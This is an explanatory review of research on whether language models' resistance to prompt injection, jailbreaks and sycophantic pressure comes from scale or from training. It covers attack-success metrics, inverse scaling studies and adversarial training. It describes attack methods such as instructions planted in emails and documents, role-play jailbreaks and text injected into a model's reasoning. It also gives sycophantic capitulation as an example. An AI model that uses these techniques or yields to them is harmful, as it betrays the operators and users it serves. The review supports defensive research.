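# Is resistance to manipulation a capability that emerges with scale or a trained disposition?

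## What resistance to manipulation is and how it is measured

Businesses now use large language models, which are neural networks that generate text, as assistants that answer customers, read email, browse websites and write code. Much of the text these assistants read comes from people other than their operator, and some of those people try to divert the model from its task. Resistance to manipulation means keeping to the legitimate task, rules or facts despite input designed to move the model off them, while still doing the legitimate work.

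Models differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. One explanation is that resistance comes with general ability, so a model that is larger or reasons better recognizes manipulation that works on a smaller one. The other is that developers have to train models specifically to resist. The answer matters a lot for small models, because developers often train them on a larger model's output, and that training may not pass on the larger model's resistance.

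### Four kinds of manipulation

In direct prompt injection, a user writes a message meant to override higher-priority instructions. For example, a developer might tell a recipe assistant to discuss only cooking, and a user might then write that the rule no longer applies and ask for a poem about trains.

Indirect prompt injection plants an instruction in third-party material that the model reads while working. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and a line in the email tells the assistant to write the summary in rhyme. The user may never see that line. Agents are vulnerable partly because of their design. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

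A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model help with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, if a developer has trained a tutoring model never to hand over finished homework, a pupil might ask it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answers. A direct injection also comes from the user, but it is meant to override an instruction in the prompt rather than a trained refusal.

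A user can pressure a model into a wrong answer without disguising the attempt. For example, a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user against the evidence or against its own earlier correct answer.

A single score cannot cover all of these. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of shopping agents, checks whether the agent kept to the user's original purpose under indirect injection. It does not check this under direct injection, because the attacker's text has replaced the user's instruction, leaving no original purpose to compare with.

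### How training makes a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer trains a network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. The network learns grammar, facts and considerable skill in the process. The resulting base model continues text but does not consistently follow instructions.

Instruction tuning trains the base model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question, whereas a base model might continue with more questions. The model must still learn whose instructions to follow.

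In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, judge which of two responses is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred one. This training shapes much of how a model responds, including when it refuses.

In reasoning training, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and is rewarded when the final answer is correct. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result.

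Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next fragment of text. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. Distillation can replace some of the other training stages or be used in addition to them.

The training recipe is all the data, objectives and stages that a developer uses after pretraining, including safety training. Two models of the same size can have very different recipes, and outsiders seldom learn much about them. For example, the account of the training process in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers everything after pretraining in one sentence.

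### Capability, disposition, or one through the other

A capability is what a model can do when its training or prompt directs it to, and researchers usually gauge general capability by benchmark scores. A disposition is how a model tends to act, which training can change while general capability stays about the same. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 illustrate the difference. The company had a "helpful-only" variant, which has reduced training against harm, run simulated influence campaigns on social media. The variant reached median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the fully trained model refused to take part. The fully trained model probably didn't refuse because it lacked the ability, since a closely related model could do much of the task. However, turning down an open request is easier than withstanding a disguised one, so these results don't establish whether resistance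 to manipulation is a capability or a disposition.

If resistance is a capability, it should rise with model size or benchmark scores even when nobody has trained for it. More capable models would notice planted instructions more often, just as better readers notice more flaws in an argument. If resistance is a disposition, models of equal ability should differ widely depending on who trained them and how, and further training should raise or lower a model's resistance without changing its benchmark scores.

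A third possibility is that a model's ability may determine how well it can learn resistance, while training determines whether it learns it at all. Size alone would then add little resistance, but the same safety training would produce more of it in a larger model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern, in which larger models learn resistance from fewer examples, although size alone does not guarantee it.

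These accounts are hard to tell apart using released models. The largest model in a family may also have had the newest training recipe and the most safety work, in which case resistance that rises with size fits all three. Cleaner tests hold the recipe fixed and vary the size, or hold the model fixed and vary the training.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most studies measure resistance to manipulation by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A lower rate means a more resistant model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. The rate depends on which attacks researchers choose, how they define success and how they combine the results of repeated tries.

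A model can fail a test case even without an attack, so counting every error after an attack overstates the attack's effect. Suppose a spam filter misjudges 20 emails out of 100, and an attacker's additions make it misjudge 20 more. Counting every error after the attack gives 40%, but half of those errors have nothing to do with the attacker. Counting only the 80 emails that the filter got right beforehand gives 20 out of 80, or 25%. Howe and colleagues use the second method, and for harmful requests they include only those that the model refused before the attack. They point out that a mistake under attack might otherwise reflect a lack of ability as easily as a lack of robustness. The correction matters most for small models. On harmful requests, the smallest model they tested, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), behaved correctly in only about 56% of cases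 without an attack, compared with 98% for a model with 14 billion.

The same rule applies to user pressure, since a model can only abandon a correct answer that it gave in the first place.

Test prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak study and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid answering, including a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activity, so answering the other nine doesn't show that a model failed to resist manipulation.

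Then there is the judge, often another language model, which decides whether each attack worked. If *a* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = (share of real successes caught) × *a* + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − *a*).

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. On the first model's responses, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second model's responses, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally resistant. Chouldechova and colleagues use a case with these totals to argue that researchers should report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

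A low ASR also means little if the model achieves it by refusing everything. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends reporting task performance alongside attack outcomes. An assistant that deletes a suspicious passage instead of ignoring the instruction in it may also remove something the user needed.

### When inability passes for resistance

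ASR can also make weak agents look more resistant than they are, because it counts only the attacks that an agent carries out successfully. In a hypothetical test, a weak and a strong email assistant each read 100 emails containing a planted instruction to copy the message into the user's calendar. The weak model tries to obey in 80 cases but uses the calendar correctly only 10% of the time, so it creates 8 entries. The strong model tries to obey in 20 cases and uses the calendar correctly 95% of the time, so it creates 19. With an ASR of 8% against 19%, the weak model looks more than twice as resistant, even though it tried to obey four times as often.

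One remedy is to count attempts as well as completed attacks. Another is to have the user directly ask each model for the calendar entry first, then score only the emails for which it succeeds. The weak model succeeds on 10 and follows the planted instruction in 8 of them, or 80%. The strong model succeeds on 95 and follows it in 19, or 20%.

Real agents show the same effect. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing agents and found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not finish what the attacker wanted, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) ran 864 test cases on agents that operate a computer and recorded attempts separately from successes. Every agent attempted the attacker's task more often than it completed it, with attempt rates as high as 92.5%. GPT-4o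 often never reached the page with the planted text, so its response to that text could not be tested in those runs. The paper therefore added a setting that starts the agent at that page, where the highest success rate was 66.2%. In later runs, where agents had to navigate the whole task themselves, the success rate was 83% for an agent built on the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% for one built on its successor, Opus 4.6, which had stronger defences.

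Scoring rules can introduce the confound without anyone noticing. *Heads of Security* (2026), which tests a defence against injection, counts a run that exceeds the limit on text length as a failure at both the user's task and the attacker's. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but it also means that a model that rambles past the limit is scored as having resisted the attack.

This matters for the capability hypothesis because, when a test requires a hijacked agent to do something difficult, ASR can rise as models improve even if their willingness to follow an attacker's instructions has not changed. The same effect can hide a real gain in resistance.

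### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

An ASR also depends on what is counted. A rate per attempt divides successes by all attempts. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt worked, so it depends on how many attempts the attacker had. A rate over *k* attempts estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 2% and *k* = 15, it is about 26%, so the same model could have an ASR of 2% in one study and 26% in another.

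Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

The formula cannot convert one unit into the other, because real attempts are not independent. On an indirect-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate after 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for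 a hundred, compared with the 99% expected if attempts were independent.

Most of the shortfall probably arises because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that 2% is an average over ten scenarios, one in which 20% of attempts succeed and nine in which none do. Fifteen attempts at each scenario will almost surely produce a success in the first and none in the others, for a total near 10% instead of 26%. Attempts that reuse one trick also tend to fail together, which lowers the total. An attacker who learns from each failure raises it, since later attempts have better odds than earlier ones.

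The measured difference between two models can depend on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of 17. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37, a ratio of less than three. The overall success rate also depends on which attempts are included. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging.

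Changing the unit of measurement can reverse a result. When Anthropic added a filter against injected text to its model Claude Mythos 5 in coding tests, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small may well be noise, but a reader who saw only one of these measures would not know that they disagreed.

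### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs the same stored attacks against every model. It is cheap and repeatable, but it becomes less informative over time because developers can train against attacks they already know. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target model or its defence behaves. CAISI compared the two on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from late 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then used one set of tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks that had been held back from development.

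Developers do not all use the same kind of test. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 reports a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better. Anthropic reports how often adaptive attackers succeed, where lower is better. Readers can infer little from these figures about how the two companies' models would compare on the same test.

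Even when all models face the same fixed set of attacks, their ranking depends on which models those attacks first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on every other model, but none that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A test set drawn mainly from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look close to invulnerable, and one drawn from a single model's failures will put that model at a disadvantage. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the score it reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

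## When larger models are easier to manipulate

A planted instruction can divert a model only if the model can follow it. A very small model may summarize an email poorly whether or not the email contains a command, because it does not reliably follow commands. A larger model understands the command and may carry it out, so attacks can succeed more often as models grow. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as model size or training compute increases.

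Suppose *f* is the share of planted instructions that a model could carry out, and *r* is the share of those that it ignores. Then

ASR = *f* × (1 − *r*).

The strong hypothetical email assistant described earlier ignored more of the planted instructions than the weak one, but it still had the higher ASR because its *f* was 95%, compared with 10% for the weak one. *f* cannot exceed 100%, so once a model can follow almost any planted instruction, making it larger can raise the ASR only by lowering *r*.

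Some evidence for the mechanism comes from models without instruction tuning. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned such models to resist injection and found that attacks succeeded up to 90% less often than against GPT-3.5. The models still tended to obey imperative phrasing, probably because web text is full of tutorials, and those that wrote better text were easier to attack. GPT-3.5 differs from these models in many other ways, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole difference.

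*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a model that follows instructions perfectly would carry out injected instructions exactly as written. The paper tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, so this is a prediction. It also depends on what following instructions means. If the developer has told a model to ignore commands in emails, a model that follows instructions perfectly will ignore them. The ability to obey any command makes a model easier to divert, but this should be offset at least partly if the model can also keep track of which command takes priority. Both abilities could grow with size, so only experiments can show which has the larger effect.

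### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known early experiment came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions in 2022 and that the organisers gave awards to 11, including one on prompt injection.

Each of the injection task's 1,000 prompts told the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. Several ordinary sentences followed, each with its correct output. The last sentence contained a command, such as a request to list some fairy-tale characters, and the correct response was to repeat or capitalise it like the others. People find this easy, and human checkers agreed with the intended answer in every case they sampled.

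The organisers scored models by their loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct continuation, so a lower loss is better. In the published examples, the correct continuation is the first word of the copied sentence. A model that gives that word a 90% probability has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30.

The smallest models had a high loss, which fell as training compute increased to about 10^21 arithmetic operations. Among the GPT-3 models, that point lies between the versions with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Beyond it, loss rose in every series, so performance followed an inverted U. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models could not copy or capitalise, that models near 10^21 operations could pick up the pattern from the examples, and that larger ones began to act on the command.

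They also tested one family of Anthropic models at 15 points during training. The larger models improved and then got worse, while the smaller ones only improved, perhaps because their training ended before they reached that point. This supports the explanation, because each model's ability grew while its parameter count stayed the same.

The large models that did worst came from two series with further training on human preferences, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This training makes models better at following instructions, which could also make them easier to manipulate. The Anthropic series was trained for dialogue, but the organisers tested it with plain text, which may have affected its results.

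The loss metric makes the upward trend harder to interpret. Suppose a medium-sized model gives the correct word a 40% probability and a wrong word 60%, while a large model gives them 10% and 90%. If each model outputs its most likely word, both fail, yet loss rises from 0.92 to 2.30. So part of the measured trend could reflect growing confidence in a wrong answer rather than more frequent failure.

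Scoring only the start of the output can also hide a successful attack. In the comments on the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*, a reader posted a response in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 copied the last sentence correctly and then obeyed the command in it. The first word was right, so the metric would have counted the response as correct. According to the comments, changing the case of a single letter in one prompt made the same model predict the correct word with more than 99% probability. One of the task's creators replied that the dataset varied its wording and included other tasks, and doubted that such details would change the overall trend.

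### Whether the trend reverses at larger scale

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with model size and then recovered. They propose that each task contains an easier "distractor task", and that medium-sized models learn to do the distractor while only larger ones learn to ignore it and do the real task. For injection, the distractor is following the most recent command.

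Wei and colleagues still classed prompt injection as inverse scaling, along with three other tasks, although the largest model did slightly better than the second largest. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the scaling curve U-shaped, so performance fell and then rose as model size increased.

| PaLM model | Loss with the original prompt | Loss with one added example, different for each test | Loss with one added example, the same for every test |
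|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 62 billion | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 540 billion | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The original prompt already showed the model how to copy ordinary sentences. The added example was a complete test case, so it also demonstrated resistance by showing the correct response to a sentence containing a command. The largest model gained a lot from this example, but the smallest model still had the lowest loss in every column. Some of the gain may have come from simply repeating the first word of the demonstration's command, because the commands in the published examples open with the same word.

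McKenzie and colleagues also found that more examples improved the trend on injection. They still expected injection to keep showing inverse scaling, because developers trained models without distinguishing instructions from user input or from the model's own output. They said training with special markers for each part of the input could ease the problem. The paper includes GPT-4 results on five of the tasks, but not on injection.

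Letting a model reason before it answers also improved performance on many of the contest's tasks. Wei and colleagues left the injection task out of that experiment because of its loss metric. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) allowed Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 to reason for longer on nine of the tasks. Performance mostly held steady or improved, but the experiment varied the length of reasoning rather than the size of the model.

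A later study, *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024), measured the text that models wrote. It gave models questions to translate, each preceded by a line telling them to answer the question instead. An output counted as a translation if it ended in a question mark. When translating from English into German or French, GPT-3 and its first instruction-tuned versions did best at 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and much worse at 175 billion. Two later OpenAI models, also with 175 billion parameters, reversed the decline. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on code or better instruction tuning was responsible, but they could not test either idea.

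Meta's Llama 2 also got worse with size when the prompt contained no example. Adding one sample translation removed most of this effect. The chat-tuned version of Llama 2 got worse and then better as size increased. Some of the apparent resistance was an inability to translate. When asked to translate out of English without an example, Llama 2 often just repeated the English question, which counted as a success because it ends in a question mark. Sun and Miceli-Barone excluded those results from their claim of inverse scaling.

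They also found that models more often answered a question instead of translating it when it was in English, the language they knew best, and took this as a further sign that familiarity strengthens the distraction. But even without an attack, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower when translating from English to German than from German to English, and under attack the gap was 14 points. The effect of English therefore does not seem specific to injection.

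### Language models as document rankers

Some search systems use a language model to rank documents by relevance, so a document's writer has a reason to plant text that promotes it. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of planted text: an instruction to choose the document, and a new definition of what counts as relevant. In the simplest setting, the model first compared two documents without an attack. The researchers then planted text in the document it had rejected and counted the attack as a success if the model switched its choice.

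The table shows the ASR per comparison in this setting and the ranking quality (from 0 to 1) in a second experiment, where the model repeatedly chose the best of four documents. The last column is the average loss of ranking quality when every irrelevant document contained planted text.

| Model | ASR, told to choose the document | ASR, relevance redefined | Ranking quality without attack | Quality lost under attack |
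|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
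| Flan-T5-XL 3B | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Google's Gemma-3 models mostly became more vulnerable with size. The smallest model's result is weak evidence because it could barely rank documents even without an attack, scoring 0.23 for quality compared with 0.51 for a standard keyword search. The increase in vulnerability from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter model is more informative because both could rank documents.

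Alibaba's Qwen-3 models show no such pattern. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, switched to the planted document 99.9% of the time when told to, more often than any larger Qwen-3 model. It also ranked documents slightly better than keyword search, so it was not just failing at the task. For a command this simple, *f* may already be close to 100% in a small modern model, leaving little room for larger models to do worse. When the planted text redefined relevance, the ASR fell from 75.3% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the next size up, then rose above 95% as size increased further. Neither size nor ranking ability explains this. Moving that text to the other end of the document cut the 32-billion-parameter model's ASR from 95% to 58%, so a detail of the attack can matter as much as a large difference in size.

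Better rankers also lost more quality under attack, partly because their original scores were higher. As a share of the original score, the loss was 55% for the smallest Qwen-3 model, 74% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 66% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The upward trend remains but is less steep than in the raw losses.

Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, shows that a good ranker need not be easy to attack. Without an attack, it and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B both scored 0.69 at ranking. Under attack, Flan-T5-XL's score did not drop, while Llama's fell by 0.41. Yin and colleagues attribute this resistance to Flan-T5-XL's architecture, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Another possible explanation is that Flan-T5-XL is poor at following unfamiliar instructions, which would let it rank well and still have a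 low *f*. When asked to output a full ordered list, it never produced a valid one, even without an attack.

These experiments used fixed attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker. To plant text in every irrelevant document, an attacker must know which documents are irrelevant and be able to edit them all, which Yin and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The direction of the trend varies across other recent tests. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests agents on indirect injection, found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano, but only 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), which covers harmful requests, Gemma-3's rate of unsafe responses rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 15.6% at 12 billion, then fell slightly to 14.5% at 27 billion. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that injections succeeded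 most often against a mid-sized Qwen-2.5 model.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models against text planted in web pages and found that small models were the most vulnerable. The text diverted them in 4.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized models and 1.2% for large ones. The gap between small and large models depended on the page's format. Larger models made better use of the structure in a page's code, and reducing the page to plain text removed that structure. Greater ability seems to have helped these models tell a page's content from their instructions. However, some of the low rates came from models that failed before producing a usable answer, according to the paper.

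### Text placed in a model's own reasoning

Inverse scaling also appears when the misleading text is in the model's reasoning instead of its input. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three families of open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted text at the start of a model's written reasoning and let the model continue.

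When the inserted text was a short piece of reasoning about a different question, the smallest model in the main family, R1-Distill, scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models were better at recognising such text as irrelevant when asked, but also more likely to continue it. The gap between small and large models narrowed with longer inserted text.

The researchers then inserted harmful requests, and text urging the model to answer them, while the model worked on a harmless problem. In all three families, the smallest model was the least diverted and gave the fewest harmful answers. But when nearly the same text arrived in the user's message, larger models in the R1-Distill family resisted better than smaller ones.

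Since the models were the same in both tests, size alone cannot explain the two opposite trends. Safety training may mostly cover requests from users, so larger models learned to refuse those but not instructions written into their reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not vary the training, so this remains a guess. The practical risk is also uncertain. Users of commercial models usually cannot write into the model's reasoning, but text from a search or another tool may reach it.

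### From untrained to trained models

These studies show that general ability does not by itself bring resistance. Making a model larger, or better at following instructions, without teaching it which instructions to ignore may make it easier to divert. This counts against the view that resistance simply emerges with scale. It does not show that larger models are harder to make resistant, because that would require comparing models of several sizes given the same training against injection. The contest's models had general instruction and preference training at most, and most of the newer studies used released models without modifying them. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* is an exception because it fine-tuned its models against injection. The models that wrote better text were still easier to attack, but writing quality is not the same as size.

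To show that inverse scaling persists after training against injection, a study would have to apply one training recipe to models of several sizes and find that *r* falls as they grow. It would also need to adapt its attacks to each model and count only planted instructions the model can carry out, because otherwise a rise in *f* could look like a fall in *r*.

The closest evidence from several sizes of one model points the other way. When Wei and colleagues included a demonstration of how to treat a planted command in PaLM's prompt, loss fell from 1.7 to 0.4 at 540 billion parameters and from 2.2 to 1.2 at 62 billion. A demonstration in a prompt is much weaker than training and lasts only as long as the prompt, but the larger model learned more from it here.

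## Model size with and without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues, a team centred on the research organisation FAR.AI, attacked models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They then put most of them through the same kind of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks that have worked or nearly worked against it, and attacked them again.

Their attacks add a short string of mostly meaningless text to the input. Larger models are better at following instructions, which probably causes the inverse scaling seen on prompt injection. That skill doesn't make them more vulnerable to these attacks, because the string contains no command.

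### Size without safety training

The cleanest evidence comes from Pythia, a family of ten open models that share the same design and pretraining data and differ almost only in size. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models, which are newer and more capable but less well documented. They gave each base model an output layer that chooses between two labels, then trained it on 20,000 examples of one task.

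Each of these six tasks has only two possible answers, so it is always clear whether an attack worked. In Spam, the model classifies an email as spam or not, and in IMDB, it classifies a film review as positive or not. In Helpful and Harmless, it picks which of two conversations shows the better assistant. In PasswordMatch, it checks whether two passwords are the same, and in WordLength, it picks the longer of two words.

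The team used three attacks. RandomToken tries random strings until one changes the answer. GCG uses the model's internal calculations to improve a string step by step. BEAST builds a string piece by piece without those calculations. Their ASR counts only examples that the model got right before the attack.

The effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

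Greater skill at the task doesn't explain this pattern. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, accuracy without an attack rose from 86.1% to 95.5% on IMDB and from 87.6% to 96.0% on WordLength. The gains were about equal, but the larger model was harder to attack only on IMDB.

Reward models, which score responses during preference training, give equally uneven results. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which as far as they knew had no adversarial training. In three of their attacks, they edited a bad response up to 512 times and counted a success if it outscored a good one. In the fourth, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted a success if its score rose.

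| Reward model | ASR, random edits | ASR, word swaps guided by the model's internals | ASR, natural-sounding word swaps | ASR, unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model withstood edits best, and the largest did about as badly as the smallest. Unrelated sentences fooled the largest model most often, though only about 2% of the time. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger reward model is not necessarily more robust.

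### A theorem linking robustness to capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness does grow with a model's capacity. Their theorem concerns in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. An adversary may change the tasks that the model faces, but only by a limited amount, ρ. The theorem then limits how large the model's average error can become:

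worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + *C*₁ρ√(*d*/*m*) + *C*₂ρ²/√*N* + a small term of order 1/*N*.

Here *d* is the number of input variables in each task, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ don't depend on ρ, *m* or *N*. Capacity is *m*, the width of an attention head (a component that controls which parts of the input the network draws on). A larger *m* shrinks the second term, so the model can tolerate a larger change before its error passes a given limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable change grows with √*m*, so a model needs four times the width to tolerate twice the change.

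The proof covers a network with a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. Its tasks are linear regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and both the inputs and the weights are normally distributed. The proof also assumes that training has found the best possible solution, which in this setting is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, so the remaining doubt is how far the result applies to real language models.

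The most important assumption is about how sensitivity scales with width, *m*. Width enters the proof through this assumption, because *m* appears in neither the formula for ridge regression nor the paper's basic limit on how sensitive the predictions are. To a large extent, then, the theorem assumes that wider models are less sensitive and works out what follows. Since the third term doesn't shrink as *m* grows, extra width eventually stops helping unless the prompt also contains more examples.

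Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still scored above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 Instruct model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one, at 0.60 against 0.57. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having more layers.

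Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen model scored almost the same once they could do the task. This is evidence that some robustness comes with capacity rather than with later training. But a model that still answers correctly when most labels are wrong must be relying on what it already knew, whereas the theorem is about learning from the examples. The paper also reports that models scoring below 70% without an attack had almost no robustness, but this is largely a result of how it measures robustness, since those models are below the passing mark before any attack.

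Wrong labels are bad evidence rather than instructions. A model can cope with them by being good at the task, so it makes sense that capacity helps. But being good at the task doesn't enable a model to judge whether to obey a command in an email.

### Size combined with safety training

In their seventh task, Howe and colleagues tested whether models would refuse harmful requests while under attack with GCG. They used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training. This time, each larger model was more robust than the one before. The researchers suggest that the larger models had learned more from their safety training.

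That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the refusal experiment differs from the other six in both task and training, and there was no set of Instruct models without safety training to compare with. The 14-billion-parameter model also had a harder test than the smallest model, because requests that a model failed to refuse before the attack were excluded, which removed far more requests from the smallest model's test. This probably makes the advantage of size look smaller than it is.

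The advantage also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured attackers' success per unit of computing against Qwen2.5 Instruct models. From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter model, success per unit fell by a factor of 19.7 for GCG but only 2.6 for JailBroken, which uses prewritten jailbreak prompts. Each query to the larger model takes more computing because it has 14 times as many parameters, so much of the fall for GCG may reflect this extra computing rather than greater resistance.

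An early experiment at Anthropic varied size and training together. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make an assistant behave badly in conversation. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they had. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt
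- the same model with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a version with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 responses and used only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, to earn high ratings from the scoring model

The researchers measured success by the workers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, and by the scoring model's rating of the worst response in each conversation. By the scoring model's ratings, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. By the workers' ratings, no version showed a clear trend.

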